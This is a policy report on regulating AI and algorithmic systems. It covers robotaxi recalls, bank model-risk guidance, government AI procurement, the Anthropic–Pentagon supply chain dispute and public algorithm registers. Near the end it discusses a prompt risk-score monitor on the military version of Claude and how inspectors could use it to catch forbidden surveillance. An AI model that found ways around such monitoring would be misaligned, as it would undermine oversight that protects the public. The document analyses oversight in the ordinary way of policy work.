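On 2 October 2023 a human-driven car in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi braked, hit her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with her still underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's permits for driverless cars. It said the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. The DMV also said Cruise had at first shown officials video that ended before the dragging, but Cruise disputed this account. Two days later Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide, and in November it recalled 950 vehicles to change what the software did after a collision.

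The suspension took Cruise's driverless cars off the road, as anyone in San Francisco could see. It is harder to tell whether the new software worked. Cruise reported that an updated car would have stayed where it was in the same situation. But Cruise returned to the road only with human safety drivers, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024, so nobody saw how the fix performed in driverless service.

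Cruise was also required to report the crash to NHTSA. Its first reports left out the dragging, and the company later paid the agency a $1.5 million penalty. In a separate agreement with federal prosecutors, it admitted to submitting a false report and paid $500,000. These sums are small for a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its permits cost Cruise far more.

### Waymo and the school buses

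In August 2025 Waymo released software that changed how its cars predict what other road users will do. Some cars then stopped for a school bus with flashing lights but drove on because the software determined that they were blocking the bus. Waymo described the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | A Waymo car passes a school bus, the first known case of the fault |
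| 17 October 2025 | NHTSA opens an investigation, prompted by media reports |
| 30 October 2025 | Waymo decides to send out a fix ahead of its normal schedule |
| 5–17 November 2025 | Waymo updates every affected car |
| 10 December 2025 | Waymo files a recall for 3,067 vehicles |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the fix was adequate |

Waymo had finished the update more than three weeks before it filed the recall, so the recall changed nothing in the cars. The investigation may have led Waymo to act sooner, but Waymo's engineers were also looking into the problem in October, after noticing that their cars were passing buses more often. The recall added a public explanation of the fault and a stated remedy that others could test.

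School buses in Austin, Texas, carry cameras that record vehicles passing them illegally. *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (Axios, 2025) reports that the school district told NHTSA of five more incidents involving Waymo cars in November, after the company said it had updated its software. Some of those cars may not yet have had the final update. By late January the district had documented a total of 23 incidents, and a spokesperson told Education Week (2026) that they had continued after the recall.

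At least one later incident had a different cause. The NTSB, the federal board that investigates transport accidents, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for a school bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan a query about whether the bus had active signals. The worker wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the bus, as did five other vehicles. A regulator that tested only the software would have missed this failure, because the remote worker made the mistake.

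In November 2026 NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo finished the update, and it opened what it calls a recall query, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). This sounds like proof that the fix failed, but it isn't. The fault existed for about two months before the fix, and roughly nine school months followed it. With invented numbers, the record could look like this:

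| | Incidents | School months | Incidents per month |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the fix | 20 | 2 | 10 |
| After the fix | 27 | 9 | 3 |

In this example, 57% of the incidents came after the fix, even though the monthly rate had fallen by 70%. If the fleet had grown, the rate per car would have fallen even more. Outsiders can't do this calculation with the real figures because NHTSA's filing treats the total number of incidents as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026). Waymo says it has had no citations since March. That is encouraging, but a citation needs a police officer or a camera, and part of the period fell in the summer holidays.

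A monthly count of bus encounters and illegal passes would largely settle the question. Waymo's cars record their surroundings, so the company could probably produce one. NHTSA could publish it without revealing anything about how the software works.

### California's freeway ban

Waymo's problems at roadworks allow a clearer comparison between a recall and a permit, because both applied to the same company within a few months. In April 2026 six Waymo cars drove past closure signs into freeway construction zones in Phoenix. On 18 May seven more drove between cones into closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo stopped using freeways, updated its software and began using freeways again on 25 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), which covers 3,871 vehicles.

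The update did not solve the problem. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo cars were involved in eight more closed-lane incidents between 1 October and 6 November and three on 9 November. One car also tried to pass police officers who were slowing traffic on a freeway.

On 11 November the DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from California's freeways. The restriction applies to Waymo's permits for both commercial service and driverless testing (*DMV Grounds Waymo Robotaxis on California Freeways, Including LA*, 2026). The department cited an "imminent hazard to public safety" and said the incursions had recurred despite corrective action (Paoletto, *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*, 2026). Waymo then took its cars off freeways in every market (Potter, *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After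 A Series Of Incidents*), although the DMV has no power outside California.

On 19 November Waymo filed two more recalls, each apparently covering its whole fleet of 4,488 vehicles. One was over how the cars handled closed freeway lanes, a problem for which Waymo still had no permanent fix. The other was over how they handled police hand signals at junctions, and followed a collision in which something had briefly blocked the car's view of an officer. Waymo had finished the update for the hand-signal problem on 6 November, according to Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026).

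The June remedy relied on software that did not work well enough. The DMV's restriction works whether or not the software improves, because a car that stays off the freeway can't enter a closed lane there. It also requires Waymo to persuade the department that its cars are ready, whereas after the earlier recall Waymo decided for itself when to return. The obvious remedy next time is to require evidence before the cars return, such as a set number of supervised passes through real roadworks.

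This is strong evidence that the regulator changed behaviour, but much weaker evidence that it reduced harm. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in the closed-lane incidents. It also says its cars are involved in 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers. If that holds on freeways, some passengers who now travel with a human driver instead are at greater risk. But an average over all roads is a poor measure of the risk to workers behind the cones, and a single serious crash there could kill several people. The DMV was probably right to act before that happened, but it should publish what Waymo must show to regain its freeway permission.

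### Model risk management in banks

A bank that relies on a bad model may lend to people who can't repay, so bank supervisors have long taken an interest in models. On 4 April 2011 the Federal Reserve issued guidance known as SR 11-7, which defined a model, roughly, as a method that uses statistics, economics or mathematics to turn data into estimates. The definition covered both credit scores and interest rate forecasts, and it later applied to machine learning without any change to the text.

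Banks were to keep an inventory of their models, listing each one's purpose, limits and state of validation. People who had neither built nor used a model were to validate it by checking whether its design made sense, whether it still worked as conditions changed, and whether its predictions came true. Banks were still expected to validate models they bought from vendors, which New York's employers struggle to do with their hiring tools.

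Suppose a model predicts that 200 of 10,000 borrowers will default, and 320 do. The validator should notice and ask for a correction. Whether the model is corrected depends on what SR 11-7 called "effective challenge", meaning critical analysis by objective, informed people who can get a model changed. These people need the knowledge to find faults, a reason to speak up, and enough standing to win the argument, and a junior analyst whose bonus depends on the head of lending lacks the last two.

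Early in 2012, JPMorgan Chase's validators approved a flawed new model for measuring the risk of a large portfolio of credit derivatives, and the reported risk roughly halved. The bank's own investigation later found that staff had been copying figures by hand between spreadsheets, and that one formula divided by a sum instead of an average. The bank lost more than $6 billion on the portfolio.

One failure doesn't show that the guidance was useless. Examiners' reports on banks are confidential, so outsiders can't count how often a validator stopped a bad model. According to RiskTemplate (2026), a compliance blog, insurers, asset managers and financial start-ups also adopted SR 11-7 as their standard because it was the most concrete document available. This is evidence that the guidance influenced firms' paperwork, but not that it improved their models.

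On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced this guidance with a looser text, issued by the Fed as SR 26-2. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says the new text is expected to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. According to RiskTemplate, the previous threshold was $1 billion. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026) reports that the agencies also withdrew 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models and a 2021 statement on models used against money laundering.

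The new text has less force as well as less detail. One of the agencies, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, said that "non-compliance will not result in supervisory criticism", according to RegReport's *Banking regulators revise model risk management guidance, rescind previous* (2026). Supervisory guidance is not law, but fear of an examiner's criticism gave banks a reason to follow it. The agencies also scaled the work to the risk, which was enough to meet the fair concern that a small bank can spend a great deal documenting a model that hardly affects its business. They didn't need to tell large banks as well that they could ignore the guidance without criticism.

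The new guidance excludes generative AI and AI agents, according to Patomak's *Banking Regulators Replace Comprehensive Model Risk Management Guidance with Risk-Based Approach*. It covers other kinds of AI, so a neural network that scores loan applications is within its scope. A language model that summarises each application for the loan officer is not, though a misleading summary could also lead the officer to wrongly refuse a loan. Examiners can still act against unsafe practices under their general powers, and lending law still applies. In July, CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026) noted that the agencies planned to ask the public for information on generative and agentic AI.

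### What the stronger cases share

Regulators got the clearest results where someone could count the failures, the company could lose its licence, and the law required it to report at least some of what went wrong. New York's hiring law is a useful test of whether these conditions matter, because almost none of them apply there.

| | Can outsiders count failures? | What can the company lose? | Must it report failures to a regulator? |
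|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | Recalls, but not errors that nobody notices | Permission to sell the device | Yes, serious ones |
| Robotaxis in California | Crashes, and violations that someone films | Its permit | Yes, for certain crashes |
| Models in large banks | Examiners can, but the public mostly can't | Its banking licence, in extreme cases | Examiners can demand its records |
| Hiring tools in New York City | Rarely, since applicants don't know why they were rejected | Up to $1,500 per violation | No, though it must post an audit summary |

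The hiring law produced few audit reports and no known change in any tool, as the pattern predicts. But this is only one case, and the law's loopholes and weak enforcement could also explain the result. An employer that risked losing a licence could still have decided that the law didn't cover its software.

Waymo is a better test of how much the licence matters, because the company and the fault stayed the same while the regulator's power changed. Its cars kept entering closed lanes after a recall, but stopped using freeways once the DMV restricted its permits. For banks, the licence seems to matter less than daily attention from examiners, because everyone involved knows it would be absurd to close a large bank over one faulty model.

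None of these features is strictly necessary. OpenAI fixed the security flaws that government testers found in ChatGPT Agent within a business day, though it had no licence to lose. But the fix cost little, the attack was easy to demonstrate, and OpenAI had its own reasons to fix the flaws. A regulator needs more power when a fix means losing business, as it did when Waymo took its cars off freeways.

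Hiring regulators could copy the counting and reporting without creating a licence. To find problems without waiting for complaints, a city could require vendors to report selection rates every quarter for each employer and each version of a tool, and to report within days any fault that had wrongly rejected applicants.

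## Procurement: the conditions a buyer can impose

A public body that can't license or fine an AI vendor can still refuse to buy from it. For example, a city can make quarterly reports of its hiring software's selection rates a condition of the contract. This requires no new law, and it could reach much of the AI that governments use, because few public bodies build their own. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 employees involved in buying or governing technology in seven US cities, five of which couldn't develop AI themselves.

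### The steps of a public purchase

Suppose a state benefits agency wants software that flags claims as possible fraud. A full purchase has roughly six steps, and the agency can ask for something different at each.

| Step | What the agency does | What it can demand |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Decides what problem it has and whether AI would help | A comparison with doing the job another way |
| Tender | Publishes its requirements and invites bids | Test results, known faults, sources of training data |
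| Evaluation | Scores the bids | A trial on the agency's own past cases |
| Contract | Negotiates binding terms | Performance thresholds, audit rights, logs, notice of model changes |
| Monitoring | Checks the software in use | Regular results, incident reports, a new test after each change |
| Renewal or exit | Extends the contract, invites new bids or leaves | A passed test before renewal, and all its data in a usable format |

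Vague contract terms are hard to enforce. If a contract promises "high accuracy", the agency and the vendor can argue for years about whether 80% is high. A stronger clause might require agency staff to investigate 200 randomly chosen flags from the software each month. If more than 20 prove wrong, the agency would suspend the software and stop paying until a corrected version passes the same check.

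Other contract terms help make that one effective. Notice of model changes lets the agency know when to test again, and the logs let it trace a wrong flag to its cause. The right to take its data elsewhere matters from the first day, because a vendor has little to fear from a complaint if the customer can't leave.

Kim and Kesari (2026) warn in *How State Governments Should Purchase AI* that an agency largely loses the chance to negotiate once it signs a contract. But the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied had to sign before they could use software behind a vendor's paywall, and several employees regretted the terms once harms appeared. One city that was struggling to reach its vendor found that its contract allowed only five support calls. A short paid trial before the main contract would avoid some of these surprises.

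### Purchases that skip the steps

Johnson and colleagues, who held their interviews between December 2023 and June 2024, report that most AI reached these cities without a formal tender. Cities let staff buy cheap items at their own discretion, often with a purchasing card, on the assumption that a low price means low risk. That assumption is reasonable for office supplies such as pencils but can fail for AI. One city ran a generative AI pilot that cost $5, and in another an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker. An IT leader in a city with loose rules said the department often learned of such purchases only afterwards.

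A city can also get AI without a new purchase. Vendors add AI features to software the city already uses, under a contract it signed before the features existed. Palantir, a data-analysis company, gave New Orleans predictive policing software as a "philanthropic gift".

A third route is to join a contract that another government has already negotiated. Kim and Kesari report that more than four in five of the state AI contracts in a dataset the Electronic Privacy Information Center compiled in 2023 went through one cooperative programme, NASPO ValuePoint. Buying together could give small governments bargaining power they would not have alone. But if the state that leads the negotiation does not ask for audit rights, every government that joins later goes without them too.

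The obvious fix is to choose which software to review based on what it does rather than what it costs. One city in the study already centrally reviews every vendor arrangement, including donations. Another built its AI review into the online system it uses for all purchases, so staff can be fairly confident of catching each one. Neither method covers employees who open a free chatbot in a web browser; staff rules and training are needed for that.

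### Vendors that withhold information

Even when a city asked the right questions, vendors often refused to give accuracy figures for different demographic groups or to say whether they would train their models on the city's data. They often cited intellectual property. That is an understandable reason not to hand over model weights, but it is much harder to see how a table of error rates would help a competitor copy the product.

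Other cities didn't know what to ask or how to judge the answers. One team bought a chatbot without discussing the risk of false answers with the vendor. A privacy specialist in another city described asking vendors for a statistical measure of fit and not knowing whether the answer was good. Reform efforts have mostly produced lists of questions and left each city to decide which answers are acceptable.

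Whether a city could reject a product depended partly on who in the city had the authority to do so. One city had made AI review compulsory, so its IT director was able to turn down a purchase when the vendor called basic performance information "proprietary". Another city stopped paying for Zoom because its staff were uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. In other cities, reviewers could only advise, and purchases went ahead even after vendors failed the city's own standards. Staff also struggled to switch off AI features in office software their cities depended on.

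Monitoring after the purchase was patchy. The maker of a gunshot-detection system gave one city neither performance results nor advice on how to measure performance, so the staff invented their own measures. Seven of the 19 employees thought the vendor should do the monitoring. But the vendor has little reason to report a bad result, and a city has information the vendor doesn't, such as whether officers found any sign of a shooting when they arrived.

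The refused purchase and the cancelled subscription are evidence that a buyer can keep a system out of use. In another case, after a vendor disclosed the limitations of its autonomous drone technology, the city changed its rules to avoid using it in settings where it was less accurate. But Johnson and colleagues didn't interview vendors, and they found their participants through professional contacts, mostly in large cities, so their study can't show how often these outcomes occur.

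### What state contracts contain

Kim and Kesari looked at the contracts themselves. They classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah.

| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number |
|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate, such as what happens in a natural disaster | 77% | 2,900 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights and reporting duties | 5.3% | 200 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 |
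| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 90 |

The 90 fairness provisions in the last row could cover at most 90 of the 215 contracts, so at least 125 contracts, or about 58%, had none.

Shares of provisions are a rough guide, because one strong audit clause is more useful than fifty weak ones, and a contract for a spam filter may not need bias testing. Kim and Kesari also count indemnification as boilerplate, although a clause that makes the vendor pay for discrimination claims could influence its behaviour more than a promise to be fair.

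The contracts in the 2023 dataset also lasted seven years on average, and a vendor might replace its model many times in that period. Kim and Kesari propose shorter terms, standard clauses that follow NIST's risk framework, and a rule of "no test, no renewal".

### Michigan's fraud-detection system

Kim and Kesari's main example of a bad contract is the one for the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS. Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency hired the company Fast Enterprises in 2013 to build and run the system, which used algorithms to look for fraud. Over the next two years, MiDAS wrongly accused tens of thousands of unemployed people of fraud. The state later paid $20 million to settle a class action. According to Kim and Kesari, the contract had no meaningful provisions on algorithmic transparency, bias testing or independent performance audits. Neither did the contract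 for the system's replacement, which Michigan signed with Deloitte in 2022 for about $78 million over ten years.

Their figures for MiDAS are inconsistent. They put the contract at $47 million in one place and $52 million in another. Their total of "over $125 million" for both systems fits either figure, because the replacement cost $78 million and the sum is about $125 million or $130 million. They also give both 34,000 and 40,000 as the number of people falsely accused. The agency's later review probably explains the difference. It covered about 40,000 fraud findings that the software had made alone and judged about 85% of them, or 34,000, to be wrong. The larger number therefore seems to count all the automated accusations, not just the false ones.

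Kim and Kesari also cite a "93% false-positive rate" from an earlier and smaller review. The 93% is the share of accusations that were false, but a false-positive rate is the share of honest people whom a system accuses. A contract that confused the two could approve software whose accusations are mostly wrong. Suppose software checks 1,000,000 honest claims and 1,500 fraudulent ones. It catches every fraud and wrongly accuses 20,000 honest people. It is right about 98% of all claims, yet 93% of its accusations are false. A clause that required 98% accuracy would have allowed this software, so the threshold has to apply to the share of accusations that are correct.

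Better contract clauses alone probably wouldn't have stopped MiDAS. With 85% of accusations wrong, a clerk who checked 20 of them would have expected to find 17 mistakes, and the agency needed no special contract right to check. The agency also made the accusations itself and collected penalties from the people it accused. Audit rights in a contract belong to the buyer, so the unemployed, who weren't parties to the contract, couldn't have enforced a clause that the agency ignored.

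Requiring staff to review each case might not have been enough either. When the agency reviewed fraud findings that a person had played some part in, it still judged about 44% of them wrong.

Clauses that took the decision out of the agency's hands would probably have helped most. The contract could have required an outside test before launch, with the results going to the legislature as well as the agency, and could have barred automatic accusations until the software passed. That would probably have exposed the fault before it affected thousands of people. But a state keen enough on automation to skip a check of 20 cases might not have agreed to such terms. The accused also needed proper notice and a hearing before they had to pay anything, and the law should provide both, whatever the contract contains.

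### San José's review

In San José, California, the city's Digital Privacy Office rates the risk of each purchase a department requests. Low-risk requests proceed without further review. For high-risk requests, the office assesses the likely impact and the vendor fills in an AI FactSheet, which covers the training and test data, the model's characteristics, its performance and how the vendor updates it. Cybersecurity and privacy staff review the answers, and testing and monitoring follow. Kim and Kesari write that the office does this without a dedicated budget line.

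The tiers let the few available experts spend their time on software that might send police to somebody's door, rather than on software that sorts photographs of potholes. This works only if the first rating is accurate, because a department could get a fraud detector approved in a day by describing it as an "office productivity tool."

San José also launched the GovAI Coalition in 2023, which now has members in about 900 government agencies and shares templates such as the fact sheet. Vendors can't sit on its procurement committee. Shared templates save vendors work too, since they can reuse their answers. They also make refusing to answer riskier, because the next customer will probably ask the same questions. Most of the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied planned to adopt only the parts of the templates they considered most important.

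A fact sheet is still a vendor's account of its own product. It becomes more useful if the contract makes each answer a warranty, so that a false accuracy figure is a breach for which the city can claim damages.

San José's review is a sensible procedure, but there is little published evidence of its results. Kim and Kesari don't report how many purchases the city has refused or changed because of its reviews. Johnson and colleagues keep their cities anonymous, so readers can't tell whether their examples of refused purchases came from San José. The city could fill this gap with little effort by publishing the number of requests in each tier, the number it refused and the terms it changed, perhaps alongside its public inventory of algorithms.

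### Federal purchasing rules

The US government is a large enough customer to change a product that a single city has to accept as it is. The White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) has issued three memoranda that apply to federal agencies:

- M-25-21, from April 2025, covers the use of AI. Agencies must test "high-impact" systems and assess their effects before use, monitor them afterwards, and stop using those that fall short unless a senior official grants a waiver.
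- M-25-22, from the same month, covers buying. It tells agencies to protect government data in their contracts and avoid dependence on one vendor.
- M-26-04, from December 2025, requires contracts for large language models to include two "unbiased AI" principles, truthfulness and ideological neutrality.

The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other agencies use, drafted a standard clause to put this policy into practice. The law firm Wiley's *GSA Delays Rollout of AI Procurement Terms and Conditions* traces the clause to M-25-22. GSA released the first draft, *Basic Safeguarding of Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), on 6 March, and companies objected to much of it. *GSA Issues a Revised Proposed Clause Governing AI Data-Safeguarding Requirements* (Pullin, Kramarczyk and Robbins, 2026) compares that draft with the 17 June version.

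| | March draft | June draft |
|---|---|---|
| What it covers | Any AI used in a GSA contract | Language models that process government data, with some exemptions |
| What the government may do with the AI | Use it for "any lawful Government purpose" | Use it for the purposes in the contract |
| Refusals | The AI must not refuse a request because of its vendor's own policies | This rule is gone |
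| Foreign AI | Banned | Contractors must use American models as much as possible |
| Truthfulness and neutrality | Contractors must make "commercial efforts" | Contractors must ensure both |

Both drafts let the government test the AI at any time with undisclosed benchmarks. None of the seven cities described a right this strong. An agency that runs its own tests doesn't depend on the vendor's figures, and the vendor can't tune the product to questions it has never seen. The March draft also asked vendors to make reasonable efforts to give agencies 30 days with a major new version before withdrawing the old one. Both drafts require vendors to give notice within seven days of identifying a change that might increase bias or weaken safety.

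The same secrecy is a problem in tests for neutrality. Two reasonable people can disagree about whether an answer on immigration is neutral, and a vendor can't prepare for an undisclosed test of it. A contractor that fails can lose the contract and have to pay the costs of removing its system. The June draft improves on this by requiring a cap on those costs and requiring the government to reveal its benchmarks if it cites bias as grounds for action against a company. An agency that wants to test fairly could have outsiders of differing politics grade the same answers and publish how often they agree.

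Comments on the June draft closed on 3 August 2026. It isn't clear whether the GSA has since made the clause final.

### The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

The words "any lawful" had already caused a much larger dispute. American defence and intelligence agencies have used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the Pentagon gave the company a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn the Pentagon, which the administration now calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those on lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans.

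On 24 February 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, or perhaps invoke the Defense Production Act to compel it to supply Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth announced the same day that no military contractor could do any business with the company. The formal supply chain risk designation followed in early March. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out these events.

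Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told the Pentagon that Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, given the harm a mistake could cause. The company also argued that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier.

The Pentagon argued that a supplier must not hold a veto over military operations. The America First Policy Institute's *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* defends this position, arguing that decisions about war belong to officials who answer to the president and the public, and that a vendor that can withhold or alter critical technology creates a danger even if it intends no sabotage. Officials also said they doubted that the software would keep working because an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in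 an operation abroad. Amodei had told the Pentagon before the designation that the company did not object to that use.

Two courts have reached different results under different laws.

| | Federal district court in California, 27 August | D.C. Circuit appeals court, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Law behind the designation | A 2010 defence procurement provision | A 2018 law on supply chain security |
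| The risk it covers | An "adversary" may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" may manipulate a product so as to deny its function |
| Result | Unlawful | Lawful, by two votes to one |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic for its public criticism | Because Anthropic refused an essential contract term |

The California court found that Anthropic can't reach, change or shut down a model once the Pentagon has it. It also found that the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The court noted that a senior Pentagon official emailed Amodei about the contract the day after the formal determination, saying "we are very close here".

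According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), the appeals court majority considered future versions of Claude. It reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, that the Pentagon can't use the same version for ever, and that the 2018 law doesn't require a bad motive. Judge Henderson, dissenting, thought that "manipulate" in that law meant deliberate subversion, and that Congress had not aimed the law at a contractor that openly enforces its own terms. She warned that the next vendor would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

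Testing might have narrowed this disagreement. The California court found that the Pentagon and its cloud providers already evaluate each new Claude model before they approve it, and that the government's record contained no explanation of why this wasn't enough. The Pentagon could fairly answer that no finite set of tests rules out a rare failure, though that is also true of every other company's models.

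The appeals court said it did not disagree with the California ruling on the older law. The two decisions are harder to reconcile on free speech, since they give opposite accounts of why the government acted. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the rehearing, because in three major cases since 2018 it had reversed panels that sided with the executive (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*). For now, the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic under the 2018 law stands.

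### Who should set limits on use

The dispute mixes two questions that different parties should decide. One is whether a model is good enough for a task. The vendor knows a lot about how its model fails and the military knows the task, so neither should decide alone. A contract could bar a use until the model passes a test that both sides agreed on beforehand and a third party runs. This would work much like a crane's load limit, which restricts what the crane can lift without giving its manufacturer a veto over the building site.

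A contract is a poor place to decide whether the state should do something at all, however well the software works. The people under surveillance have no part in it and may never see its terms. The contract also lasts only as long as the buyer needs that vendor. Hegseth told Anthropic that the Pentagon had many other suppliers who had never raised such concerns. If one of them signs, Americans lose whatever protection Anthropic's terms gave them. Limits on surveillance and autonomous weapons should therefore come from legislators, who can bind every agency and every supplier.

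Legislators have not settled the matter, however, and an "all lawful uses" term protects people only as well as the law does. Until they do, a vendor should be free to refuse a sale, and the government should be free to buy elsewhere. The California court noted that nobody disputed the Pentagon's right to choose its supplier. The Pentagon also has a reasonable interest in what its contractors build into military systems, since it would depend indirectly on any use of Claude there. That interest doesn't extend to stopping a contractor from using Claude in its commercial work, as Hegseth tried to do in his announcement. Few companies will refuse a contract term if they can lose unrelated customers for doing so.

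### Checking how a customer uses a model

The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found that Anthropic's two limits were purely contractual and that the company had no technical means to enforce them, couldn't read the military's prompts and couldn't directly see how the Pentagon used Claude. The Next Web reported that Amodei said in June 2026 that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had played in an American strike that killed children at a school in Minab, Iran. The Pentagon's targeting system reportedly ran Claude at the time.

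If Anthropic built the limits into the model by training it to refuse, the model could refuse an order, which is just what the Pentagon fears. The appeals court's reading of the 2018 law would also make such training look like a supply chain risk. The training would work badly too, because a request to summarise one person's phone records looks innocent, and the model can't detect that it is the ten-thousandth such request that day.

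An inspector inside the government is more promising. The military version of Claude already has a monitor that gives each prompt a risk score. It can't block anything, and Anthropic can't see the scores. The Pentagon's inspector general, or cleared staff of a congressional committee, could use the scores to choose which records to read. They could then tell Anthropic only whether they had found a breach, and give the details to Congress.

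The scores matter because random checks would miss rare abuses. Suppose the military sends a million prompts a month and 50 of them belong to a forbidden surveillance programme. An inspector who reads 3,000 at random has only about a 14% chance (1 − 0.99995³⁰⁰⁰) of seeing even one. An inspector who instead read the 3,000 prompts scored as riskiest would find the programme in the first month if most of the 50 were among them. To recognise abuse in prompts that look harmless individually, the inspector would also need to know which operation each belonged to.

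The contract would then have to specify what happens after a breach. If Anthropic could withdraw Claude immediately, the Pentagon would be right to worry about losing it during an operation. A notice period would address that concern. The Pentagon gave itself up to 180 days to remove Claude from its systems, so it has already estimated how long an orderly exit takes.

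## Public registers, impact assessments and incident reports

Most people affected by government software can't inspect its contract or its logs. Some public bodies publish information about their systems, mainly in three forms. A register lists the algorithmic systems that public bodies use, with a standard entry for each. An impact assessment, usually written before launch, describes whom a system could hurt and what its operator will do about it. An incident report describes a failure or harm that has happened.

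Registers, impact assessments and incident reports all rely on readers who can act on the information. Suppose a welfare office uses software to choose which claimants to investigate. A claimant who finds the software in a register can ask a lawyer whether the office was allowed to use it. An official who reads an alarming assessment can postpone the launch, and a regulator that receives ten reports of the same fault can order a correction. Data & Society's *Assembling Accountability* (2023) divides this work among regulators, advocates, technologists, companies and scholars, who would work together to identify a system's effects and act on them.

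*Designing transparency for government AI*, an article on an OECD website, argues that earlier publication could have reduced the harm in several scandals by letting outsiders point out risks before launch. This is plausible if such outsiders exist and someone has to listen to them. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute mentions one such outsider, a Canadian immigration lawyer who uses published assessments to work out how software influences decisions about his clients.

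### Registers in the Netherlands, Britain and New York

| | Netherlands | United Kingdom | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must register | Nobody by general law, though ministries have made promises | Central government, as a matter of policy | City agencies, under Local Law 35 of 2021 |
| Latest count | 1,424 entries (April 2026) | 125 records (spring 2026) | 86 tools used in 2025 |
| Earlier count | 109 at launch in December 2022 | 59 in May 2025 | 31 in 2022 |
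| Who decides what belongs | Each public body | Each public body | Each agency |

A rising number of entries in a public register may mean that agencies are using more algorithms or that they are disclosing more of them. Distinguishing the two would require an independent inventory of the algorithms in use.

The Dutch register was patchy at first. In February 2024 it had 291 entries, and most municipalities had not published their high-risk algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024). A 2025 letter to the Tweede Kamer, the lower house of parliament, reported that the tax office had 84 "impactful" algorithms but had published only 35 entries. The benefits agency did not plan to finish registering its own until 2026. These gaps remained even though a scandal over childcare benefits, in which the state wrongly accused nearly 35,000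 parents of fraud, had brought down the government in 2021.

Entries can also leave out information readers need. Of the ten most recently changed entries in the Algorithm Register in mid-April 2026, seven had an empty impact assessment field. One was for a recruitment tool, already in use, that its operator had classed as high-risk. Ten entries are a small sample, and an empty field doesn't prove that nobody did an assessment, but a job applicant reading that entry would learn little about whether the tool had been assessed.

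The Dutch parliament had asked whether registration should become a legal duty. The junior interior minister replied in September 2025 that it should not for now (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). He did ask the government's audit service to check the quality and completeness of the entries, a check that most registers lack.

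Britain's experience suggests that departments publish more records when they are required to. The government published its Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, a template for describing algorithmic tools, in November 2021. *Making the Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard (ATRS) mandatory across government* (Data in government, 2025) reports that 59 records were online in May 2025, and that departments had added 53 of them in the previous 12 months, after the standard became compulsory. The voluntary period had produced about six. Even under the mandate, teams that agreed in a meeting to submit their records did not necessarily do so at once, a data ethics official told the Open Government Partnership.

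The government met its target of publishing, by the end of 2025, a record of every tool that departments had identified by March 2025. The target didn't cover the public bodies attached to departments, or tools that departments had failed to identify. In March 2026 officials studied how well the records increase public understanding and trust, according to the Government Digital Service's *Working in the open*. Trust is an odd goal, because an accurate record of a bad system should reduce it.

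New York City's list of algorithmic tools is detailed. The NYC Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (2026) describes, for example, a model that the child protection agency uses to predict which children are most likely to suffer severe harm. The agency opens about 50,000 investigations a year and uses the model to pick about 3,000 for an extra quality check. The entry gives the number of observations the agency used to train the model (815,284), but not how often the model's predictions are right.

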